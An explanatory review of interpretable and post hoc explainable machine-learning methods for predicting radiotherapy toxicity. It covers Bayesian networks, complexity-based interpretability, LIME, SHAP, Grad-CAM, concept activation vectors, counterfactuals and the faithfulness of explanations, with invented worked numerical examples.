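In the diagram of a Bayesian network, each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the first. A table at each node lists those probabilities. The clinician enters what they know about the patient, and software updates the probabilities of the other variables. The diagram also shows that once the clinician knows the values of all the nodes with arrows leading directly into pneumonitis, nodes further back add nothing to the prediction.

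Luo and colleagues present a network for lung cancer that jointly predicts tumour control and pneumonitis of grade 2 or worse. Predicting both suits the decision an oncologist faces during treatment, because a higher dose may improve tumour control but worsen pneumonitis. The inputs include the doses to the tumour and lungs, three genetic variants, and blood levels of several molecules before and during treatment. The network performed better than a simpler one that treats all the inputs as independent, but Luo and colleagues note that the confidence interval around its performance is still relatively wide.

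With 15 nodes, the diagram fits on a page, but some of the nodes are hard to interpret. An oncologist knows what a lung dose is, but two of the inputs are changes in texture statistics computed from images, with names such as "GLSZM_ZSV". An arrow from one of these to tumour control means very little to most doctors, so the network fails Lipton's test of decomposability at these nodes.

Readers may also interpret arrows as causal. Luo and colleagues count causal inference among the strengths of Bayesian networks, but they acknowledge that it is hard to learn from data a graph that faithfully represents causes. They see promise in networks that combine data with causal patterns supplied by experts. In a network learned from data alone, it is safer to read an arrow as "helps to predict" than as "causes".

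The tables become too large to fit on a page before the diagram does. If every variable has two values, a node with three incoming arrows needs a table with 8 rows, and a node with ten needs one with 1,024.

### Counting parts

Barragán-Montero and colleagues write that interpretability is hard to quantify and that researchers have mostly done so by measuring complexity. For a tree, they count the nodes. For a linear model, they count the coefficients that are not zero, and call the model sparse if there are few. Developers can make a model sparse during training with a method called LASSO. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

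$$\text{error}(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

where λ sets the price of each unit of coefficient. At a high enough price, a coefficient that reduces the error only slightly goes to exactly zero, and the input drops out of the formula.

Counting a model's parts is objective, but it ignores what those parts are. A formula with three organ doses and a formula with three texture statistics both score 3. Barragán-Montero and colleagues point out that complexity measures in general exclude the model's content.

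In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) instead measure how deep a tree of yes-or-no questions, drawn from a fixed set of simple ones, must be to imitate any given classifier. They prove that there are only three possibilities, provided that the set of questions is itself simple in a technical sense.

- No tree can imitate the classifier to any desired accuracy. This happens if the high-risk patients form a disc on a graph of age against dose, and every question concerns age alone.
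- Trees can imitate it as closely as anyone wants, but no general limit exists on how deep they must be. This is the case for the same disc if the questions can use any straight line across the graph.
- A single maximum depth is enough for every accuracy and every population of patients. This holds for the disc if a band of empty space separates the high-risk patients from the others.

Bressan and colleagues call the classifier interpretable only in the last case. Even then, the tree may be far too deep for a person to read, and the theory does not provide an efficient way to find it.

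### The cost of answering questions

Another approach measures how much computation it takes to answer a question about a model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering it for the first belongs to a strictly lower complexity class.

Several of their questions concern sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason for a prediction is a set of the patient's inputs that guarantees the prediction whatever the values of the others. In symbols, let **x** be the patient's inputs and *S* now a set of them. Then *S* is a sufficient reason if

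$$f(\mathbf{x}_S;\, \mathbf{z}_{\bar S}) = f(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{for every possible } \mathbf{z}$$

where the inputs in *S* keep the patient's values and all the others take their values from **z**. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any input from it destroys the guarantee.

The invented tree labels a 75-year-old with lung disease and a V20 of 34% as high risk. The V20 is a minimal sufficient reason for that label, since changing the other features would not change the label. Age and lung disease together are another, because a patient of that age with lung disease is high risk whatever the V20. Both reasons are minimal because no feature can be dropped from either, but only the V20 is the smallest, since it is a single feature.

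Computer scientists call a problem easy if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows an easy way to find one, and most researchers believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably remain hard even for a machine that solved every NP problem instantly. A #P-complete problem requires counting solutions, which researchers believe is even harder.

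The first four rows below show Barceló and colleagues' results for trees, linear classifiers and neural networks with yes-or-no inputs. The last row comes from *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024).

| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| How small is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
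| How few inputs must change to alter the prediction? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the rest give a positive result? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| How small is the smallest set of inputs that decides the prediction for every patient? | Easy | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

How hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason depends on the type of model. In a linear classifier, a program can compute how much each input contributes to a patient's score, rank the inputs, and add them from the top until the rest can no longer change the result. In a tree, inputs interact, so the program may have to search through a very large number of sets, although checking whether each set is sufficient is easy. In a neural network, checking even one set is hard.

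These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are more readable than neural networks, though two of the five questions are no easier to answer for linear classifiers than for networks. Neither trees nor linear models come out as more readable than the other, because each is easier on some questions. Using a more refined measure, Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, a restricted kind of network is more interpretable with 6 layers than with 36.

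The bottom row is less intuitive, because a linear classifier is easier than a tree for one patient but harder for all patients together. Bassan and colleagues explain that the set of inputs that matters across all patients is unique, which greatly shortens the search in a tree. In a linear classifier, even an input with a tiny weight matters if some combination of the other inputs brings the score almost exactly to the threshold. Checking whether such a combination exists is a well-known hard problem.

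An additive form does not guarantee that a model's explanations are easy to compute. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty depends on the model's curves and on the values its inputs can take. If each input has a short fixed list of possible values, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for every kind of additive model in the paper. If inputs vary continuously, as doses do, it remains easy for smooth curves but becomes hard when the components are neural networks or combinations of many trees.

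Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability, and they have good reason to be cautious, because their results describe the worst case. Marques-Silva (2024) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability* that programs often solve NP-hard problems quickly in practice, though medium-sized and large neural networks have remained difficult.

A larger problem is that what is easy for a computer can be hard for a person, and vice versa. A program can check a sufficient reason in a decision tree with 10,000 nodes almost instantly, but no doctor could read the tree. Conversely, anyone can understand a rule that labels patients as high risk if they have at least 10 of 20 risk factors, but a patient with all 20 has 184,756 minimal sufficient reasons for that label, since any 10 of the factors are enough.

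A sufficient reason must also hold for impossible patients, because the definition lets the remaining inputs take any values, including a mean lung dose of 5 Gy with a V20 of 60%. No plan can produce that combination, because if 60% of the lung receives at least 20 Gy, the mean is at least 12 Gy. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies what happens when a second model screens out unrealistic inputs. The screening model may have to be much more complex than the tree, and finding a sufficient reason can then become NP-hard, even though it is easy for the tree alone.

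### Redundant conditions in a tree

A decision tree's prediction is usually explained by the path the patient followed through the tree. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) argue that this path often contains conditions the prediction does not need.

Suppose the 75-year-old with lung disease had a V20 of 22% instead. The path to the high-risk leaf would then have three conditions: a V20 of 30% or below, lung disease, and age over 70. The last two are enough, since the tree would label this patient high-risk at any V20. A doctor who reads all three might conclude that the low V20 contributed to the high risk, or that the label would change if the V20 rose.

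*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a quick way to detect this. A condition on the patient's path is redundant if every path to a different prediction still contradicts at least one of the remaining conditions. Here, one low-risk path requires no lung disease and the other requires an age of 70 or under. The patient has lung disease and is over 70, which rules out both paths, so the V20 condition can be removed. Removing the age condition instead would leave one of the low-risk paths open, so that condition has to stay.

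Izza and colleagues proved that a path in a decision tree can be longer than the necessary explanation by any amount, even in the smallest possible tree for the task. They also found redundant conditions in trees from textbooks and research papers, in the output of several training programs, and in trees that other researchers had proved to be optimal. Some paths had more redundant conditions than necessary ones. They warn that in medicine the extra conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter for the diagnosis.

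They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means giving short explanations, and their argument depends largely on that condition. The tree is still simulatable in Lipton's terms, because the path correctly records the questions that led to the prediction. The objection shows that some of those questions may not have affected the prediction. For a clinician deciding what to do about a high risk, knowing which questions made a difference is often more important than knowing the full path.

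A computer can remove the redundant conditions in negligible time, and the shortened explanation is exactly true of the tree. A hospital that shows staff the path behind a prediction could easily show the shortened version as well. However, Marques-Silva notes that even minimal explanations can be too long for a person to take in, and describes research on smaller sets of inputs that make the prediction very probable instead of certain.

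### The reader and the clock

According to Barragán-Montero and colleagues, readability depends on the model's complexity, its representation, the user's expertise and the time available. Every measure so far covers only the model. If one of these four factors is unfavourable, the others have to compensate. When time is short, as in an emergency, the model must be simpler, its presentation clearer, or the staff better trained.

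A model's representation can change while its mathematics stays the same. Clinics often print a regression formula as a nomogram, a chart with a scale for each input. The doctor finds the patient's value on each scale, reads off the points, and converts the total to a probability on a final scale. A nomogram for the dysphagia formula would give the same 23.6% for the woman's photon plan, within the precision of reading the chart, and the doctor would not need to know what an exponential is. According to Barragán-Montero and colleagues, decision trees are also readable because their diagrams are easy to follow, not because the underlying mathematics is simple. Someone who has never seen such a diagram may still need help reading it.

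The Dutch protocol shows how the factors can conflict. Comparing two full plans takes time, so Tambas and colleagues built a tool that estimates the result from the contours alone. For each of eight organs, one linear formula predicts the mean photon dose and another the mean proton dose, mostly from how much the organ overlaps the target. These 16 predictions then go into the four NTCP formulas. An oncologist could do each step by hand, but few could keep the whole chain in mind during a consultation.

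They can use the final answer and its track record. When the tool indicated protons, the full comparison gave the same result in 92% of cases. When the tool did not indicate protons, about half of the patients still qualified for them under the full comparison. A physicist could, in an afternoon, trace one of those errors to the organ whose dose the tool had predicted incorrectly.

It is doubtful that people could understand a large neural network even with unlimited time, although Barragán-Montero and colleagues say that they could understand any model this way. A physicist who spent one second on each of 40 million parameters would need about 15 months of nonstop work, and would then have checked only the arithmetic behind one patient's dose.

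## Explainability: how a black box is explained after training

Checking the arithmetic behind one predicted dose would take 15 months, so researchers run a second method on the trained network to get an account short enough to read. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A complex model needs a separate "explanation model", which they define as any interpretable approximation of the original.

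### The general form of a post hoc explanation

A post hoc explanation *e* is the output of a procedure *E* that takes a trained model *f* and usually one patient's input *x*:

$$e = E(f, x)$$

Explaining a model after training does not change its parameters. The explanation may be a list of scores, a heatmap or an altered version of the input. Most explanation procedures also depend on choices that the clinician never sees, such as which patients to use for comparison or what value to substitute for a removed measurement. Two developers who choose differently can get different explanations of the same prediction.

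An explanation of one prediction is local. To produce a global explanation, the procedure takes a group of patients instead of *x* and describes how the model behaves across them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warn in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an input can matter a lot across all patients but hardly at all for one of them, or the other way round.

Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method only feeds inputs to the model and records the outputs. A hospital can use one on a product whose vendor keeps the weights secret, as long as staff can run the product on many altered inputs. A model-specific method works with a particular type of model and often needs access to its internals. *MRxaI* (2023), a comparison of explanation tools on brain MRI scans, lists Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP as the most common tools in diagnostic imaging. Of these, only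 Grad-CAM always has to read the network's inner layers.

| Method | Access to the model | Scope | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs only | One prediction | A short linear formula that imitates the model near this patient |
| SHAP | Outputs only, though faster versions use the internals | One prediction | A share of the prediction for each input |
| Permutation importance, partial dependence | Outputs only | Whole model | A ranking of inputs, or a curve for each input |
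| Gradient saliency | Internals | One prediction | A fine heatmap |
| Grad-CAM | Internals of a convolutional network | One prediction | A coarse heatmap |
| Concept activation vectors | Internals | All cases of one class | A score for each concept that the user chooses |
| Counterfactuals | Outputs are enough, though many image methods use the internals | One prediction | A changed input that gives a different output |

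The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls saliency maps and feature attributions "provisional approximations". Developers have to test separately how faithful these explanations are, meaning how closely they match what the model computes.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the fact that a complicated curve often looks nearly straight if you zoom in far enough. LIME fits a simple formula to the black box in the neighbourhood of one patient, in five steps:

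1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a table of measurements, these are the measurements. For an image, they are super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by removing random parts, for instance by greying out some of the patches.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
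5. Fit a short linear formula that predicts the black box's output from the parts that are present.

The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *G* is a family of readable models, Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, and 𝓛 measures how badly *g* imitates the black box *f* near the patient. For linear formulas, the measure is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies:

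$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is the list of zeros and ones recording which parts the copy retains, and *D* is the copy's distance from the original. The developer chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω allows at most *K* parts. The software selects those parts with LASSO and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

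Suppose that a black box predicts lung toxicity after radiotherapy. These invented figures are its predictions for otherwise identical patients:

| | No chronic lung disease | Chronic lung disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Low lung dose** | 10% | 15% |
| **High lung dose** | 20% | 40% |

The patient has both risk factors, so the prediction is 40%. Two factors have only four combinations, so LIME can try them all. If removing a factor halves a copy's weight, the best linear formula is 3.3 + 20 for the high dose + 15 for the disease. If a smaller σ cuts the weight to a quarter instead, the coefficients become 22 and 17, even though the patient and the black box are the same.

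Neither formula gives exactly 40% for this patient. The first gives 38.3%, because it only adds separate terms and so cannot capture that the two factors together are worse than the sum of their separate effects. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the patient. They suggest showing users how well the formula fits the altered copies, which would let a clinician discount a formula that fits poorly.

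The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No set of patches can explain this label, because the tone covers the whole picture. Patches would also fail to explain a contouring network's error if it were caused by noise throughout the scan.

When an input has more than a few parts, LIME has to rely on a random sample of altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in the result, so a second run may rank the parts differently. A list of coefficients doesn't show this uncertainty.

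LIME is often more useful to the people who build or buy a model than to the doctor using it. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a text classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. They also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. If a model relied on that number, an explanation listing it among the main reasons for a prediction would expose an error that the accuracy figure would miss.

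### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values, unlike LIME's coefficients, add up to the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and a baseline. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who contributed to it. For a model, the players are the inputs and the payoff is that difference.

In the lung toxicity example, the baseline is 10% and the prediction is 40%, so there are 30 percentage points to divide. The contribution of each factor depends on which one comes first:

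| Order | High dose adds | Lung disease adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dose first, then disease | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 20 points (20% to 40%) |
| Disease first, then dose | 25 points (15% to 40%) | 5 points (10% to 15%) |
| Average | 17.5 points | 12.5 points |

The averages are the Shapley values. For any number of inputs, the value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

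where *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in *S*. The square bracket is what *i* adds to that set. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, which is one half for each set in the example.

Lowering the lung dose would reduce this patient's predicted risk by 25 points, from 40% to 15%, but a planner who reads "high lung dose: 17.5 points" might expect a reduction of only 17.5. The high dose alone adds 10 points and the disease alone adds 5. Another 15 points, the largest part of the added risk, appear only when the patient has both. The Shapley value splits those 15 points equally between the dose and the disease, so the interaction can't be seen from the two scores.

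Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), applies this division to machine-learning models. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The baseline and the scores add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness.** An input that is absent gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much to every combination as before, its score does not fall.

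LIME's usual weights do not guarantee the first or the third property. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression computes Shapley values if it uses a different set of weights. These weights force the formula to match the model exactly when all inputs are present and when none are. In the example, the formula must give 10% with no inputs and 40% with both, and the best fit to the other two cases gives contributions of 17.5 and 12.5 percentage points.

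The proof assumes that someone has already decided what the model predicts "without" an input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the theorem leaves this choice open and that the choice affects the result. Most models cannot run with an input missing, such as the patient's age, so SHAP fills in values from a group of reference patients and averages the model's predictions.

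The effect is easiest to see in a linear formula. If the inputs are independent, Lundberg and Lee show that the score of input *i* is its coefficient times the patient's distance from the average:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

In the pneumonitis formula, the coefficient of V30 is 0.09, and the 64-year-old man's plan has a V30 of 20%. His V30 adds 0.45 to *z* if the reference patients have an average V30 of 15%, and subtracts 0.45 if their average is 25%. The same V30 would therefore appear to raise his risk at one hospital and lower it at another, although the formula predicts the same 25% risk at both. This makes a SHAP score hard to interpret without knowing who the reference patients were.

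Inputs in radiotherapy are rarely independent. Software that fills in each missing value independently of the others will run the model on impossible patients, such as those whose V20 contradicts their mean lung dose. Lu, Swisher and colleagues (2023), in *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions*, list these unrealistic cases among SHAP's main limitations, along with the amount of computation it requires. The number of combinations of inputs doubles with every added input and passes a million at 20, so most software estimates SHAP values from a sample of these combinations.

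### SHAP and blood toxicity in cervical cancer

Radiotherapy to the pelvis damages bone marrow, which makes blood cells. *Prediction of Radiotherapy-Induced Hematologic Toxicity in Cervical Cancer with Cohort-Aware Framework* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to predict which patients would develop blood toxicity of grade 2 or worse. The study included 152 women with cervical cancer who had radiotherapy without chemotherapy, and 70 of them developed this toxicity. The network's inputs were clinical details, standard dose measures, and texture statistics computed from the CT scan and the dose distribution.

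The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with toxicity above one without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On test patients, the full model reached an AUC of 0.72 (confidence interval 0.63 to 0.80), while a model using only the standard dose measures reached 0.58.

Feng and colleagues then used SHAP to rank the inputs by their average absolute score. Among the clinical details, platelet count, neutrophil count and age before treatment ranked highest, and lower counts went with a higher predicted risk. Several texture statistics also ranked high. The standard dose measures, the inputs a planner can most directly control, had comparatively little influence.

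Dose to the bone marrow may matter even if its SHAP scores are low. All the women had prescriptions between 45 and 50.4 Gy, and no plan was designed to spare the marrow. For about half of the dose measures, the standard deviation was less than a tenth of the mean. SHAP scores are based on differences from the average, so an input that barely differs between patients gets a low score however harmful it is. The ranking describes what distinguished these patients from one another, and does not predict what would happen if planners began to spare the marrow.

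The texture statistics may depend partly on who drew the contours. Two oncologists had contoured the pelvic bones at different times, and one drew consistently smaller volumes. The lower pelvis supplied the largest share of the top-ranked inputs, about 34%, but more than a fifth of the image statistics from that region differed significantly between the two oncologists' patients. A high SHAP score shows that the network used a statistic, but not whether that statistic reflects the patient's marrow or the oncologist's contouring habits.

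The published ranking also comes from only one of Feng and colleagues' five data splits. With 152 patients, another split could easily change the order. Platelet count and age ranked high, but neither differed significantly between women with and without toxicity when Feng and colleagues tested each alone.

### Explaining a model across many patients

Averaging SHAP scores over patients is one way to get a global explanation. Another is permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values across patients and measures how much the model's performance drops. Lu and colleagues note that this shows which inputs a model relies on, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the prediction.

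A partial dependence plot shows whether a model's predictions rise or fall as an input changes. To draw one for lung dose, the software sets every patient's dose to the same value, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of values. If dose is correlated with other inputs, this produces unrealistic patients. Accumulated local effects avoid most of them by varying each patient's dose only within a narrow range around its real value.

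Partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects can give different results for the same model. Lu and colleagues trained a model on 698 samples from breast masses, each with nine cell characteristics scored from 1 to 10, to predict which masses were malignant. In the partial dependence plot, the predicted probability rose with the score for "bare nuclei". In the accumulated local effects plot, it was almost flat except for a dip at a score of 2 and a notable rise at 10. Lu and colleagues trust the second plot more because the characteristics were probably correlated, which a reader could not tell from the first plot alone.

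Researchers can also use global explanations to improve a readable model. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* to predict falls among 245,614 people over 50. They trained a random survival forest, which predicts when an event will happen, and used SHAP to find which inputs it ignored, which had curved effects and which interacted. They added these patterns to a standard regression formula. The regression's C-index, a version of the AUC for the timing of events, rose from 0.805 to 0.815, compared with 0.820 for the forest.

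The explanation is less risky here because the final predictions come from the formula, and researchers can test whether each suggested term helps. But with 221 interactions, the new formula is far from simulatable.

### Gradient saliency

A CT scan has millions of voxels, and a score for each one is only useful as a picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made such pictures by asking how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If *S*<sub>c</sub>(*I*) is the network's score for class *c* on image *I*, then the value of the saliency map at pixel (*i*, *j*) of the patient's image *I*₀ is

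$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|_{I = I_0}$$

The derivative is the slope of the score with respect to a pixel's value. The software computes the slopes for all pixels in a single backward pass through the network, using the same procedure that adjusts the weights during training, so the map takes very little time to produce.

The slopes give a linear approximation of the network around this image, which is reliable only for small changes. The slope of the pneumonitis formula has the same limitation. At a V30 of 20%, the predicted risk is 25%, and the slope is 1.7 percentage points of risk for each point of V30. Extending that slope to a V30 of 30% gives a risk of 42%, but the formula itself gives 45%. The output of a deep network can curve far more sharply than this formula does.

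The absolute value in the equation removes the sign, so a bright voxel may be one where a higher value would raise the predicted risk or one where it would lower it, and the map doesn't show which. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports another weakness in pixel-level gradient maps. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps explaining "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical.

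Gradients can also explain models whose inputs are not images. In *New insights into automatic treatment planning for cancer radiotherapy*, Abrar, Jia and Chi (2025) studied a program that plans prostate treatments by repeatedly adjusting the optimiser's settings. They used integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes of the model's output along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The resulting scores link each adjustment to parts of the dose–volume histograms given to the program. A physicist could use them to check whether the program responds to the bladder's curve when the bladder dose is too high. The scores do not show whether an adjustment improves the plan, and Abrar and colleagues assessed plan quality separately.

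### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, or gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses a network's internal layers rather than individual pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where in the image the filter responded. Later layers respond to more complex patterns, and Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because it captures both these patterns and their locations.

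The method has two steps. The first gives each feature map *A*<sup>k</sup> a weight, which is the average slope of the class score *y*<sup>c</sup> over the map's *Z* cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The second adds up the weighted maps and replaces every negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

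Suppose two maps have weights of 2 and −1. In a cell where the filters' responses are 3 and 1, the total is 5 and the heatmap is bright. In a cell where they are 1 and 4, the total is −2 and the heatmap is blank. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and keeping them makes the heatmap worse at locating objects. This makes sense for a photograph, but in a prediction of side effects, the negative values may reassure a doctor. A blank area can mean either that the region did not matter or that it lowered the predicted risk.

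The heatmap is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the last layer has only 14 × 14 cells. If such a network read a CT slice 50 cm wide, each cell would be about 3.6 cm across and could include both the oesophagus and the spinal cord. The software smooths the map before laying it over the scan, which can make it look more precise than it is.

In 2019, Liang and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that predicts pneumonitis from the dose distribution. Overlaid on that distribution, the heatmap marks the regions most closely tied to the prediction, which a dose–volume histogram cannot do.

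A region of the map may be bright because dose there correlates with something else, such as a large tumour or a particular arrangement of beams, so an oncologist who reads it as lung tissue that is especially sensitive to radiation may be wrong. The map also does not show which aspect of the dose there mattered, or how much the risk would fall if the planner lowered it.

### Concept activation vectors

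A doctor looking at a heatmap has to guess what the network detected in the bright region. With concept activation vectors, the doctor chooses a concept and measures whether the network's output depends on it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed this method, called TCAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

Suppose a physicist wants to know whether a pneumonitis network responds to emphysema, a lung disease that destroys the air sacs. The physicist runs the network on a set of scans that show emphysema and a set of random scans, and records the activations, the numbers that one of the network's layers produces for each scan. The physicist then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups and points towards the emphysema activations.

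The next step measures whether a small move in that direction raises the network's score for pneumonitis:

$$S(x) = \nabla h\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr) \cdot v$$

Here *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) is the layer's activations for patient *x*, and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score. The TCAV score is the share of patients in a class for whom *S*(*x*) is positive. A TCAV score of 0.8 would mean that moving the activations towards emphysema raises the pneumonitis score in 80% of the patients with pneumonitis. The TCAV score is a global explanation, so it does not show whether emphysema mattered for any particular patient.

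Even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. They also check what the vector has captured by sorting other pictures by their similarity to it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the example photographs. Similarly, emphysema scans that all came from one scanner could mislead a hospital by producing a vector for the scanner rather than for emphysema.

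Kim and colleagues tested the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and found it useful where the network disagreed with a specialist's knowledge. A radiotherapy department could use the method to check a network before buying it, if the vendor gave access to the inner layers. But the score measures how often a concept raises the output, not by how much, and the method can't show the effect of a concept that nobody thought to test.

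### Counterfactual explanations

A planner who sees a high predicted risk may care more about what would lower it than about what produced it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people affected by automated decisions what would have changed the outcome, which doesn't require them to know how the model works. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have approved the loan at £45,000.

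Formally, a counterfactual explanation is a changed input *x′* that gives a different output *y′*. The ideal one is as close as possible to the original:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') = y'$$

where *d* measures the distance between two inputs. There is often more than one reasonable answer. With a V30 of 30%, the 64-year-old man has a predicted pneumonitis risk of 45%. Each of these changes to the formula's inputs would bring it down to 25%:

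- a V30 of 20% instead of 30%
- a scaled PET uptake of 5.75 instead of 8
- an age about 1.1 standard deviations lower

Which change is smallest depends on how *d* compares a point of V30 with a year of age, and that comparison can't be settled mathematically. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) describes the same difficulty in engineering, where several counterfactuals may be valid and it is unclear which ones, or how many, to show. One common solution is to show a few that differ from each other as much as possible.

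*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) adds that a counterfactual, besides changing the output and staying close to the original, should have realistic values and involve only things that the user can change. For a planner, that leaves only the first of the three. Even so, the counterfactual does not show that a plan with a V30 of 20% exists for this patient. It also holds everything else constant, but moving the beams to spare the lung may raise the dose to the heart, which is not in the formula.

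Wachter and colleagues emphasise that a counterfactual describes only what the model would output, and that producing one requires no knowledge of how the world works. A counterfactual therefore does not establish causes either.

The counterfactual for a scan is another scan. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that any image with a different classification would technically qualify, so what matters is how similar it is to the original. A scan of another patient's healthy brain would not help a doctor understand why a model found a tumour in this one. Counterfactuals are particularly useful when a model finds no tumour, because they can show what it would have classified as one. Methods that hide parts of the image to locate the evidence have little to locate in that case.

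Counterfactual images are harder to generate for CT than for flat images, because there are fewer scans to train on and each takes far more memory. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2025), in *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals*, adapted a method for flat images by encoding the scan slice by slice and computing gradients for only a few slices at a time. The result is an artificial scan, and a doctor comparing it with the real one has to decide which of the visible differences changed the classifier's output.

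A more controlled approach is to change one known property and leave the rest of the scan alone. For example, in a doctoral thesis at Maastricht University, *From black box to white coat* (2026), Heising systematically varied the size of the tumour given to a detection model and recorded when its output changed. This gives staff an idea of when the model might miss a tumour, in terms that oncologists already use. The method tests only the property that is varied, so a test of size would not reveal whether the model also misses large tumours that have low contrast or lie against the chest wall.

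Heising considers counterfactuals a promising alternative to heatmaps, which can be hard to interpret and may mislead professionals. But Heising concludes in the thesis that explanation methods do not yet meet the safety requirements of radiotherapy.

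## Faithfulness: whether an explanation describes the model

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computes. A heatmap that lies neatly over a tumour is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network relied on something else, such as text printed in the corner of the scan. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should define and test the two properties separately, because an explanation can have either without the other.

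### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Suppose a hospital buys a program that writes a sentence explaining each pneumonitis prediction, and its developers trained it on reasons that doctors wrote for earlier patients. The sentences will sound like a doctor's, whatever the prediction model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of program as their example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. A heatmap that correctly highlights the text in the corner of the scan is faithful but may seem implausible. A doctor might dismiss it as a glitch, although it exposes a serious fault in the network.

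Asking doctors whether an explanation makes sense therefore tests only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at the explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Comparing the explanation with the correct answer does not test faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may have to give bad reasons.

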